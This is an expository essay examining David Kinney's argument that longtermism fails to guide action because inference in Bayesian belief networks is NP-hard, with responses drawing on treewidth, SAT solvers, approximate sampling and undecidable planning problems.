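# Responses to David Kinney's claim that longtermist calculations are intractable

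## Kinney's argument and the theorem behind it

Longtermism is the view that which of our present options are best depends largely on their effects on the far future. The philosopher William MacAskill's short version, quoted in The Technium's *Weekly Links, 08/12/2022* (2022), is that "Future people count", there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Longtermists focus much of their attention on catastrophes that could end civilisation or permanently cripple it. Most of these catastrophes have never happened, so anyone who wants to act on longtermism has no record of past cases to use when judging which ones are possible.

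The philosopher David Kinney thinks that this judgement may be out of reach for a mathematical reason. In *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kinney (2022) argues that longtermism may fail to be action-guiding because an agent may have no usable way of finding out what it recommends. Kinney does not object to moral concern for future people.

In 2022 Kinney was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton and had already published on Bayesian networks, the mathematical tool central to the post. Kinney is now an assistant professor at Washington University in St. Louis. Kinney's CV lists the post under "Other Writing", separately from the journal articles. It also lists a November 2022 talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, "Computational Complexity and Consequentialism", but no journal version.

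### The premises

One of Kinney's three premises, Prevent Possible Harms, is that for any event that might occur, however far off, there is some loss of utility (roughly, of total wellbeing) so large that, if the event would cause it, we ought to take costly steps now to make the event less likely or soften its effects. This comes close to fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough harm can justify any finite cost. Kinney does not object to that. In his view, if the premise could guide us and it made us fanatics, we ought to be fanatics.

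Don't Prevent Impossible Harms is the counterpart for events that will not occur: we are never obliged to spend anything on preventing them, however large the loss would be. If Venus left its orbit tomorrow and struck the Earth, the loss would be enormous, but this will not happen, so we have no obligation to spend anything on preventing it. Kinney derives the premise from the principle that "ought" implies "can", since nobody can reduce the probability of something that is not going to happen anyway.

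The technical premise is No Efficient Algorithm. Given a theory of how all possible events are related, and one event that would be very bad, there might be no efficient procedure that always correctly determines whether the event could occur according to that theory.

As worded, the first two premises conflict. If a nuclear war might break out this century but never does, it both "might occur" and "will not occur", so the premises imply that we should and should not be ready to pay to prevent it. Kinney's mathematical restatement avoids this conflict by replacing "might occur" with "has positive probability" and "will not occur" with "has probability zero", so the argument should be judged by that version.

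The three premises imply that there might be no efficient procedure for determining whether we ought to pay to prevent an arbitrary catastrophe. To infer a failure of action-guidance from this, Kinney needs a further assumption, which he does not number among the premises but does acknowledge as "the key assumption". It says that a maxim that is meant to guide action generally must let us determine efficiently, for any given case, whether it recommends acting. Because this standard applies to every case, it would rule out even a maxim whose recommendation we could determine quickly in all but a few freakish cases, and nothing in the three premises supports a standard so strict.

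### Easy problems and hard ones

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the time needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. They put a yes-or-no problem in the class P if some algorithm always answers it correctly in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps. One that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

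The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check once somebody supplies a hint. Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is a search through Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Every problem in P is also in NP. The most famous open question in the field is whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that P = NP.

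A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. So if P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on every input. Researchers usually prove a problem NP-hard by showing how to translate, in polynomial time, each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. The usual starting point is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of values. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-hard.

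### Belief networks

Kinney models a "theory" as a belief network, also called a Bayesian network. Such a network is a graph whose nodes are true-or-false propositions. Arrows run into each proposition from its parents, the propositions it directly depends on, and each proposition has a small table giving its probability for every combination of its parents' values.

A simple belief network might have two nodes, "a giant volcano erupts" and "harvests fail", with an arrow from the eruption to the harvests. If the eruption has probability 0.01, and harvests fail with probability 0.5 if it happens and 0.02 if it does not, then the probability that harvests fail is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 0.0248. Computing the probability of a proposition from a belief network in this way is called inference. The calculation takes one line with two propositions, but n propositions have 2ⁿ combinations of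 truth and falsehood, and the obvious method adds up the probabilities of every combination in which the proposition of interest is true.

The post's definition of a belief network is looser than the standard one. Kinney requires only that each proposition's probability be the average of its table entries, weighted by the probabilities of the parents' values, and every probability distribution satisfies that. The standard definition also forbids loops of arrows and requires that the probability of any full combination of values be the product of the matching table entries. The slip doesn't affect the hardness result, because a problem that is hard for standard networks is also hard for any wider class that includes them.

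### Cooper's theorem

Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that inference is NP-hard. The version that matters for Kinney is about as modest a question as one can put to a network, namely whether a given proposition has any chance at all of being true. Cooper's name for it is PIBNETD. An algorithm for PIBNETD takes any belief network and any proposition V in it, and answers "yes" if P(V=1) > 0 and "no" otherwise. (P followed by brackets stands for probability; P alone is the complexity class.)

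The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Take this formula with three variables:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

Each of A, B and C has a node with no parents and a probability of one half. Each bracket has a node whose parents are the variables in it, with a table containing only zeros and ones: the node for "A or B" is certainly true if either parent is true and certainly false otherwise. Further nodes join the brackets two at a time. One is true exactly when the first two brackets are both true, and the final node, Y, is true exactly when that node and the third bracket are both true. The network has eight nodes, and Y is true when the whole formula is. The intermediate nodes keep every table small. A single node with all n variables as parents would also work in principle, but its table would have 2ⁿ rows, so writing it down would take exponential time.

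The three coins can fall in eight ways, each with probability 1/8.

| A | B | C | A or B | not A or C | not B or not C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

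Two of the eight rows make the formula true, so P(Y=1) = 2/8 = 1/4. In general, P(Y=1) is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, so it is above zero exactly when at least one exists. Adding two more brackets, "A or not B" and "not A or B", forces A and B to have the same value. A and B differ in both of the rows that satisfy the original formula, so the longer formula has no satisfying assignment, and P(Y=1) = 0 in its network.

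The translation is quick, since a formula with n variables and m brackets needs only n + 2m − 1 nodes. A polynomial-time algorithm for PIBNETD would therefore settle satisfiability in polynomial time, by checking whether Y has positive probability in the network built from the formula. Cooper's theorem follows, because a polynomial-time method for satisfiability would also settle every other problem in NP in polynomial time. The probability that the algorithm must distinguish from zero can be tiny. For example, a formula with 100 variables and a single satisfying assignment gives Y a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

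Other questions about the same networks are harder still, as far as anyone knows. Exact inference on Y amounts to counting satisfying assignments, whereas PIBNETD only requires deciding whether any exist. Kwisthout (2007) states that the decision version of inference is complete for PP, the class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of all candidate solutions succeed. PP contains all of NP.

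### From formulas to catastrophes

Cooper's theorem covers arbitrary propositions, but longtermists care about those that would be terrible if true. Kinney therefore defines PIBNETD-Harms, the same problem limited to propositions whose truth would be worse than some threshold. A restricted problem can be easier than the general one. If catastrophes always appeared in parts of a network with few arrows, an algorithm might handle them quickly even though it failed elsewhere.

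To close this gap, Kinney adds a premise, Independence of Bad Outcomes, that has no counterpart in the informal argument. Under this premise, no algorithm given a belief network and a threshold of badness can use the network's structure and probabilities alone to find a smaller set of propositions that must contain all the very bad ones. Kinney asks the reader to imagine a spreadsheet that identifies each proposition only by a number and lists the probabilistic relations among them. Nothing in it would show which numbers stand for disasters. Kinney reasons that any proposition might therefore be a harm, and so PIBNETD-Harms is as hard as PIBNETD.

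It doesn't follow from the lack of an algorithm for identifying possible harms that every proposition is a possible harm, because the harms could form a restricted set that is uncomputable. But the problem still seems to be hard without the premise. Suppose we build the network for a formula as before and label its final node Y as the catastrophe. An algorithm for PIBNETD-Harms must then determine whether Y has positive probability, which settles whether the formula is satisfiable. This only requires attaching a large loss to Y, and the post's set-up lets us assign losses to propositions freely. Someone could still object that no real catastrophe corresponds to the final node of such a network. That objection is about which networks describe the world, and Independence of Bad Outcomes would not answer it even if true.

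### How far the conclusion reaches

Kinney's conclusion is therefore that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can determine, for every belief network and every harmful proposition in it, whether we should act under the two maxims. He grants that this depends on an unproved conjecture. He also admits that his position is awkward, because his only evidence in the post for P ≠ NP is expert opinion, which is the kind of evidence he tells longtermists to distrust.

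Whether P ≠ NP was still an open question at the start of December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that it is true, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of the conjecture for algebraic circuits, which add and multiply. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson then put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96%. His estimate had earlier fallen from 97% to 95%, after the same two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). A day later, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow is just as sure that the conjecture is true, but writes in Computational Complexity that he does not expect to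 live to see a proof "by man or machine".

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis affects how hard we should take the problem to be. The hypothesis was that satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables, even in the standard case where each bracket holds at most three. P ≠ NP is a weaker claim. It rules out an algorithm that is polynomial on every input, but allows one that is slower than that and still much faster than 2ⁿ. Even a proof of P = NP, which Kinney suggests could open up "incredible opportunities" for forecasting catastrophes, might not make the longtermist's calculations practical. As Fortnow notes, the algorithm might be too slow to use.

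A second limit, which does not depend on any conjecture, is that NP-hardness is a property of a problem with infinitely many possible inputs, not of any single input. For a single belief network and a single catastrophe, there is one correct answer, and a program that simply prints that answer is as fast as any program can be. The theorem therefore cannot show that a particular forecaster's belief network, or the one that best describes the climate, is hard to compute with.

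Kinney is aware of this and does not treat all risks alike. The argument does not apply to climate change or nuclear war, because scientists have data-supported models of them that yield a positive probability of disaster. Its main target is extinction through artificial intelligence. In 2022 Kinney saw no comparable model for that risk and thought surveys of machine-learning researchers were no substitute, since researchers cannot do in their heads what no algorithm can do in general. Kinney therefore advises spending less on forecasting and more on building tractable models, and returning to helping people who are in danger now.

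In the post, Kinney anticipates five counterarguments: that only a few salient catastrophes matter; that only the networks our best science supports matter; that limits on harms and costs would let us ask whether a probability exceeds some threshold instead of whether it exceeds zero; that an approximate probability would be good enough; and that an event with zero probability can still be possible.

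## Worst-case hardness and the structure of real models

Cooper's theorem concerns all possible belief networks. People who estimate the risk of a catastrophe use only a few of these, and several of Kinney's readers asked why the difficulty of the others should matter.

A judge of the 2022 contest for criticisms of effective altruism, who read 170 entries, placed Kinney's among the best posts they disagreed with. The judge objected that a complexity class describes the worst case, which often has little bearing on how long an algorithm runs in practice. The judge also thought that some extremely bad arguments have the same form as Kinney's, but was not confident in the objection.

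In the comments below *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, one reader asked why the result has to cover any network, any proposition and any threshold of harm. An agent has one network and wants to know about a few propositions, such as whether a pandemic will wipe out humanity. The same reader wondered why it should be hard to look up a probability if you already have the full distribution. That would be easy, but nobody has the full distribution. With 100 propositions and at most two parents each, the tables of a belief network hold at most 400 numbers, whereas the full distribution has about 10³⁰ entries. Inference means answering a question about the full distribution using only those tables.

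Another commenter argued that forecasters must already be using tractable models, since nobody can compute probabilities from an intractable one. If so, the only important question is whether those models predict well, which most of Kinney's post does not address. To assess this objection, we need a measure of how hard a particular network is to compute with, and a complexity class does not provide one.

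### Treewidth

Suppose that 100 true-or-false propositions form a chain, in which each depends only on the one before it. Let pₖ be the probability that proposition k is true, and let aₖ and bₖ be the probabilities that the next one is true if k is true and if k is false. Then

pₖ₊₁ = pₖaₖ + (1 − pₖ)bₖ

Each step takes one subtraction, two multiplications and one addition, so the 99 steps from the first proposition to the last take 396 operations. A brute-force calculation would go through about 10³⁰ combinations of truth values.

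*Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (Peyrard, Cros and colleagues, 2015) reviews the general method, called variable elimination. It saves computation by rewriting sums like ab + ac as a(b + c), which needs one fewer multiplication. The program removes one variable at a time and stores the effect in a table covering the variables that were linked to the removed one. The tables stay small in a tree-shaped network, where the program can work inwards from the outermost branches, but some become enormous in a tangled network.

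Treewidth measures how large the tables have to get. Finding it starts with linking every pair of parents that share a child and ignoring the direction of the arrows. The propositions are then arranged in overlapping groups, and the groups are joined into a tree, so that every linked pair appears together in some group and the groups containing any given proposition form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. A chain has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and a network in which all n propositions are linked to one another has treewidth n − 1. The eight-node network built from a formula in the previous section already has treewidth 4.

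For n true-or-false propositions and treewidth w, exact inference takes roughly n × 2^(w+1) operations. This gives 400 for the chain. The cost rises steeply with w, as these figures for 100 propositions and a billion operations a second show:

| Treewidth | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | less than a microsecond |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.2 seconds |
| 30 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 4 minutes |
| 50 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 7 years |

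The number of variables matters much less than the treewidth, so Peyrard and colleagues advise checking the treewidth before giving up on exact inference. *Learning to Guide Local Search for MPE Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2026) lists some deliberately difficult networks from inference competitions. One has 1,184 variables and a width of 20, and another has 440 variables and a width of 65. If all the variables were true-or-false, exact inference would take a few seconds on the larger network and about a million years on the smaller one.

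A network with few arrows can still be hard to compute with. In a grid of 40 by 40 variables, each variable is connected to at most four others, yet the width listed for one such grid is 54. Kinney and his commenters both refer to "sparse" networks, but the property they need is small treewidth.

Many familiar networks have small treewidth. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Exact Bayesian Structure Learning* (2012) reports relatively low figures for a set of well-known benchmarks. This supports the commenter who thought that the models in use are tractable, though the low figures may partly reflect what modellers choose to leave out. Algorithms can also find an upper bound on a network's treewidth and a good order for eliminating its variables, so an agent can often find out beforehand whether a calculation is feasible. This weakens the assumption that a useful maxim must give a quick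 answer in every case.

Kinney's remark in the comments also needs correcting to account for treewidth. A reader had suggested that a fast-running copy of John von Neumann's brain would show that superhuman AI is possible. Kinney replied that, unless P = NP, even this brain would need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. But on a chain, the time grows only in proportion to its length.

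### Is small treewidth necessary?

Small treewidth is enough for fast inference. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag examined whether it is also necessary. They proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can handle large treewidth in polynomial time. Their theorem covers Kinney's question of whether a proposition has positive probability. A similar result already existed for constraint satisfaction, the problem of giving values to variables so that certain pairs of values are compatible. They translated each constraint satisfaction problem into a Bayesian network, adding at most a small constant to the treewidth, so the lower bound carries over.

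The result depends on the hypothesis, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since refuted, according to Aaronson's 2026 account. Cooper's theorem does not depend on the hypothesis and still stands, but the more precise claim that running time must grow almost exponentially with treewidth would now need a different argument. Memory may be a separate obstacle. According to *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022), a different conjecture suggests that deterministic algorithms need memory that grows exponentially with treewidth.

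Even assuming the hypothesis, the 2010 theorem also does not rule out every fast algorithm for tangled networks. Kwisthout and colleagues pointed out that an algorithm might still be fast if it exploited some other feature, such as a particular pattern of arrows. They did not know whether any such feature exists.

### Evidence from satisfiability solvers

The best evidence that other kinds of structure help comes from satisfiability, the NP-hard problem behind Cooper's proof. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver tries values for the variables. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause to the formula that rules them out. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) notes that these solvers routinely handle problems from hardware verification, software analysis and planning, often with millions of variables.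 *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) mentions their use in validating parts of Intel's Core i7 processor.

These successes are relevant to Kinney because we can turn his question into a satisfiability problem. We give each proposition a logical variable, and for every combination that a table in the network rules out, we add a bracket that forbids it. The catastrophe has positive probability exactly when some assignment satisfies all the brackets and makes the catastrophe true. If no table contains a zero or a one, there are no brackets, and every proposition has positive probability. The networks in Cooper's proof are hard because their tables are full of zeros and ones, but a forecaster modelling wars or epidemics will seldom have reason to enter an exact zero. The forecaster still has to work out how large the probability is, which is harder in the worst case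 than deciding whether it is positive.

Even the best solvers fail on critically hard random formulas much smaller than the industrial formulas they can solve, as *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) reports. So industrial formulas must have some helpful structure, but nobody has identified exactly what it is. Small treewidth doesn't explain it, because many industrial formulas have large treewidth and are still easy to solve, according to *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021).

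Another candidate was community structure, in which the variables fall into clusters with many links inside each cluster and few between them. In *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved that satisfiability remains NP-hard for such formulas. They also described a family of random formulas that are strongly clustered but, with high probability, still need exponentially long proofs in the logical system these solvers use. The evidence is also limited because researchers have rarely measured how solving time grows as industrial problems get larger, as *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) points out.

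The judge's objection therefore holds for satisfiability, where worst-case hardness has been a poor guide to practice. It is less clear whether it also holds for networks about human extinction, because nobody can yet predict which problems a solver will handle quickly. A longtermist could still run the solver, and if it finishes, its answer is correct for that network, whatever the complexity class of the general problem.

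### Tractable models and justified models

Kinney's post considers the counterargument that longtermists need an algorithm only for a few salient variables, such as nuclear war or extinction through AI. He replies that special-purpose algorithms work when a proposition is in a sparse region of its network, and that it would be strange if a proposition were guaranteed to be in such a region because it describes something terrible. He is right about that, but longtermists don't need a guarantee. They need only the networks they use to be tractable, which they can check.

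The other counterargument is that only the networks supported by our best science matter. Kinney replies that most of the catastrophes longtermists discuss are "mesoscale" phenomena, involving things larger than quantum particles and smaller than the bodies that general relativity describes. Science has more trouble making predictions at this scale, so we often can't tell which networks it supports. But the category is broad enough to include bridges, epidemics and nuclear weapons, and Kinney himself accepts models of the effects of nuclear war. Scale alone therefore does not separate the risks we can model from those we can't.

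One commenter said that real-world probabilities should have much more structure than an arbitrary set. Another suggested working with a small set of events. To predict whether Alexander Lukashenko will remain president of Belarus, for example, you could start from how long similar dictators usually last and then adjust for current circumstances, without modelling everything that might affect the outcome. This commenter thought we could build fairly sparse networks from subjective estimates in the same way.

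Kinney agreed that a sparse network with a node for an AI apocalypse is easy to write down, but he could not see how such a network would justify the resulting credences well enough to support a costly bet. To him, intelligence and the way intelligent creatures interact seemed too complex to predict without elaborate modelling.

This is a reasonable demand, but it does not depend on computational complexity. A two-node network with made-up numbers is easy to compute with but worthless as evidence. For the objection to rest on complexity, Kinney would have to argue that any model faithful enough to justify a credence about AI must also be too interconnected to compute with. That would be a serious problem for longtermists, but Cooper's theorem does not establish it, and the post gives no evidence about the treewidth of realistic models.

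Since 2022, some researchers have begun to build networks of this sort for narrower risks from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattack as a Bayesian network, using estimates from human experts and language models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks for deciding when a risk has become intolerable, but adds that a robust network would need many variables and that the approach remains underexplored in AI risk management. Neither paper is about extinction, but they show that the computation can be manageable while the quality of the inputs remains open to dispute. The exchange between Kinney and his commenters ended at roughly the same point.

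Kinney also replied to the commenter who thought that forecasters must be using tractable models. He wrote that people can reason well about some systems, and that a tennis player returning a serve may come close to the ideal. But someone who calls an event possible may be stating a credence that doesn't fit with the rest of their beliefs. Forecasters who produce numbers have done some feasible calculation, but their numbers may not follow from everything they believe. This is a fair reply to the argument that the models must be tractable because forecasters use them, but it does not apply to a forecaster who writes down an explicit network and computes the answer from it.

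Kinney imagines a spreadsheet in which nothing shows which numbered propositions are disasters. A reader suggested that this might be false in a world where intelligent agents try to avoid bad outcomes, because their safeguards against meltdowns and epidemics, for instance, might leave a recognisable pattern in the probabilities. Kinney said that he did not understand the point, since a utility function generally contains information that cannot be extracted from the probabilities alone. His claim about utility functions is correct for arbitrary networks and utilities. The reader's suggestion is more plausible for networks that describe our world, but it would not help much with inference, because knowing which proposition is the disaster doesn't make its probability easier to compute, and every safeguard adds more dependencies to the network.

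### Kinney's later work on simplified reasoning

In *Causal Structures for Evidential Reasoning*, a later introduction to a classic paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Kinney discusses how people with limited minds manage to reason with probabilities. Someone who sees a cloudy sky becomes more confident of rain without noticeable effort. Yet probability theory requires them to update by conditionalization, which means replacing their credence in every proposition with their earlier credence in it given the evidence. In general, this calculation is very demanding.

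Some philosophers think outright beliefs solve the problem, because a person who simply believes something can ignore the small chance that it is false. Staffel objects in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* that what people believe outright changes with the context, and that on one popular account they manage these changes through a process much like conditionalization. That process, which Staffel calls pseudo-conditionalization, would be as intractable as the calculation it was meant to avoid.

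Kinney's *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* (*Mind*, 2025) proposes a tractable version of pseudo-conditionalization. It depends on outright beliefs about which propositions influence which others, instead of beliefs in single propositions. For example, someone might believe outright that clouds influence rain and ignore countless other possible influences. A related paper he co-wrote, *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World*, treats people's causal models as a compromise between compression and informativeness. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the best compromise depends on how valuable the information is for the agent's decisions.

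The abstract of the *Mind* paper does not mention longtermism, so any lesson for the 2022 argument is an inference. The paper seems to concede that agents can reason with credences without being able to do inference on arbitrary networks. If people keep everyday updating tractable by having settled beliefs about what influences what, a longtermist can do the same and never face the general problem that Cooper proved hard. Kinney could accept this and still doubt that the longtermist's beliefs about influence are accurate. Explaining how people simplify their reasoning does not show that the simplified version is accurate, especially for events that have never happened. But the objection to longtermism would then rest on that doubt, and Cooper's theorem would add little to it.

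### Undecidable planning problems

In 2026 a writer on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, built on Kinney's post to make a stronger claim. Even if a genie gave us the correct probability of every possible future, we would still have to decide what to do. The writer models this decision as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the agent acts, the state of the world changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives a reward and an incomplete view of the new state. An intervention restricts which plans the agent can follow afterwards, and its value is the value of the best plan still available.

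Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that, when such a process has no final step, no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan has an expected reward above a given number r. The problem is therefore undecidable, which is worse than NP-hard because even unlimited time would not help. The LessWrong writer adds that ranking two interventions is just as hard. Any process can be preceded by a choice between entering it and accepting a safe option worth r. Entering is better exactly when some plan for the process is worth more than r, so an algorithm that could always rank the two options would solve the undecidable problem.

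Undecidability, like NP-hardness, is a property of a whole class of inputs, but many individual processes have an obvious best plan. The writer accepts that some restricted comparisons between longtermist projects are probably possible, and asks longtermists to say how they have simplified their models.

A commenter replied that longtermists often assume a short period of instability, perhaps around now, after which the world settles into a lasting state. Planning would then be no harder than planning for a process that stops once the world is stable. A fixed stopping date makes the problem decidable because there are only finitely many plans to compare, although comparing them can still take extremely long. The commenter admitted to not having studied the cited results and allowed that the best futures might be unstable.

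The writer answered that this works when the danger ends by itself, like a snowstorm, and we can see that it has ended. Deflecting a known asteroid might qualify. Making AI safe would not, in the writer's view, because the end of the dangerous period depends on what we do and may be hard to verify. Stopping the calculation after ten years would only shift the difficulty to judging how good the world's position is at that point. So a short period of danger does not automatically make planning easy, but it doesn't follow that the planning problem longtermists actually face is one of the hard ones. The commenter had asked for the mathematics and plausible examples, but neither the commenter nor the writer worked through a specific model of AI risk.

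## Approximating probabilities and comparing options

Someone deciding whether to pay for protection against a catastrophe rarely needs its exact probability. They may only need to know whether it is high enough to justify the cost, roughly how high it is, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. One commenter on *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* had expected Kinney's formal problem to allow approximate answers, and thought anyone who accepted approximate recommendations could use algorithms that need less computation.

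### Testing against a threshold

Suppose no event can cause a loss larger than b and no protective measure costs less than c. Protection can then be worth paying for only if the event's probability is above c/b. If the worst loss is 10,000 times the cost of the cheapest measure, the threshold is 0.0001. Kinney considers the proposal to check only whether the probability exceeds a threshold, and replies that deciding whether P(V=1) > ε is also NP-hard for any threshold ε between 0 and 0.5.

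The claim is true, but the printed proof does not establish it. Kinney starts from Shimony's result in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994), which concerns finding the most probable combination of values for a network's variables. He argues that a fast threshold test would tell us either that V is true with probability above ε or that V is false with probability above ε, and that we could then infer that some full combination of values is probable enough. But the two probabilities add up to 1, so when ε is below 0.5, we know without any test that at least one of them is above ε. If the rest of the proof worked, it would therefore solve an NP-hard problem with no computation, which would prove that P = NP.

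The repair is short. Take the network that Cooper's proof builds from a formula, with its final node Y, and add a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Let V be true if Y is true or the coin lands heads. Then

P(V=1) = ε + (1 − ε) × P(Y=1)

This is above ε exactly when P(Y=1) is above zero, so a fast threshold test would determine whether the formula is satisfiable. In *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout similarly uses a node whose probability is slightly higher if the formula is satisfiable than if it is not.

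The commenter HaydenW suggested that Kinney doesn't need to accept fanaticism, since the problem seems to stay hard even for people who ignore very small probabilities. The repaired proof confirms this, and shows that the difficulty comes from having to distinguish probabilities that are almost equal. With 100 variables, a single satisfying assignment and a threshold of 0.0001, an agent has to distinguish 0.0001 from 0.0001 + 8 × 10⁻³¹. An agent who gets this wrong misses a measure whose expected benefit exceeds its cost by less than one part in 10²⁶. Longtermists can tolerate mistakes that small, so the threshold result is a problem for them only if larger gaps are also hard to detect.

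### Sampling

The simplest way to estimate a probability from a belief network is forward sampling. The program tosses a weighted coin for each proposition that has no parents, then for their children, and so on, using the table entry that matches the parents' values. It repeats this many times and counts how often the catastrophe occurs. About ln(2/δ)/(2a²) runs are enough to keep the additive error (the distance between the estimate and the true probability) within a fixed amount a, with a chance δ of failing. A larger network makes each run longer but doesn't require more runs, so additive error is easy to control even in a badly tangled network.

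Approximating a probability to within a relative error is harder. An estimate within some factor of the true probability must be zero when that probability is zero and positive otherwise, so computing one would also determine whether the probability is zero, which Cooper proved hard. Kwisthout points out that this holds however large the factor is.

Kinney accepts that additive approximation is feasible, but objects that longtermists also want to update on what they observe. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an additive error below one half once we condition on even one observation. The guarantee they ruled out is very weak, since guessing 0.5 every time already keeps the error to at most one half.

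The eight-node network from Cooper's proof shows why conditioning matters. Suppose we observe that Y is true and estimate the probability of A with an error below one half. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true value is above zero, so some satisfying assignment makes A true; if it is below 0.5, some satisfying assignment makes A false. We fix A accordingly, then do the same for B and C. For example, an estimate of 0.6 for A would lead us to A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, which satisfies the formula. In general, n crude estimates, one for each variable, give us an assignment to check, and if it fails, the formula has no satisfying assignment.

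Rejection sampling has the same problem. It discards every run that is inconsistent with the evidence, so it needs more runs as the evidence becomes less probable. With 20 independent observations, each of probability one half, it keeps about one run in a million. The problem arises when we observe effects and infer their causes. If we instead observe a proposition that has no parents, we can set its value and sample as before.

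Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, found a fast method for networks in which no table entry is close to zero. It is a variant of likelihood weighting, which fixes the observed propositions at their observed values and weights each run by how probable those observations were in it. Kinney describes the condition as every combination of values having a probability strictly between 0 and 1, but this is too weak, because a table entry can be positive and still extremely small. According to Kwisthout, the number of observations must also stay bounded, although only the tables of the observed propositions and the one we ask about must avoid extreme values. A catastrophe that is very unlikely in all circumstances violates even this milder condition.

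General results therefore support Kinney against anyone who thinks that approximation is enough by itself. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij made the same point to cognitive scientists in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011). In their example, finding the most probable explanation of some observations is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum. They argue that when approximate algorithms run fast and perform well, it is because the inputs belong to a restricted class, such as networks of small treewidth. This argument also helps Kinney's critics, who can reply that longtermists use networks from such a class.

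Dechter and Rish (2003) note that some approximate methods do well without a general guarantee. Shachter and Peot (2013), in *Simulation Approaches to General Probabilistic Inference on Belief Networks*, report sampling methods that appear to perform well even in some tangled networks with extreme probabilities. Extreme probabilities can even help, as with the algorithm Poole (1993) describes in *Average-Case Analysis of a Search Algorithm for Estimating Prior and Posterior Probabilities*, which is suited to systems that work most of the time. It can be stopped at any point and gives a bound on its error. For example, if 100 independent safeguards each fail with probability 0.001, there are roughly 10³⁰ combinations of failures, but the 5,051 with at most two failures account for 99.98% of the probability.

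### How long sampling takes

Kinney also objects that precise estimates take too long to compute. He supposes that an estimate with an error of 0.05 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure takes one minute. Halving the error takes four times as long, and reducing it to 0.0001 takes 250,000 times as long, or 174 days. HaydenW asked whether Kinney had a particular machine in mind. Kinney doesn't name one, and the one minute is only an illustration. By the formula above, an error of 0.05 takes about 2,000 runs, so his hypothetical computer does about 33 runs a second, while a real one might do a million a second on a small network.

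An additive error of 0.0001 is also the wrong target for rare events. If the true probability is 0.0001, an estimate of zero meets the target but doesn't distinguish the event from an impossible one. About 3 ln(2/δ)/(r²p) runs are enough to estimate a probability p to within a fraction r of its value, as the table shows for r = 0.5.

| Target | Runs | Time at Kinney's rate | Time at a million runs a second |
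|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.05 | 2,000 | 1 minute | 0.002 seconds |
| Within 0.0001 | 5 × 10⁸ | 174 days | 8 minutes |
| Within 50% of a probability of 0.0001 | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 10 hours | 1 second |
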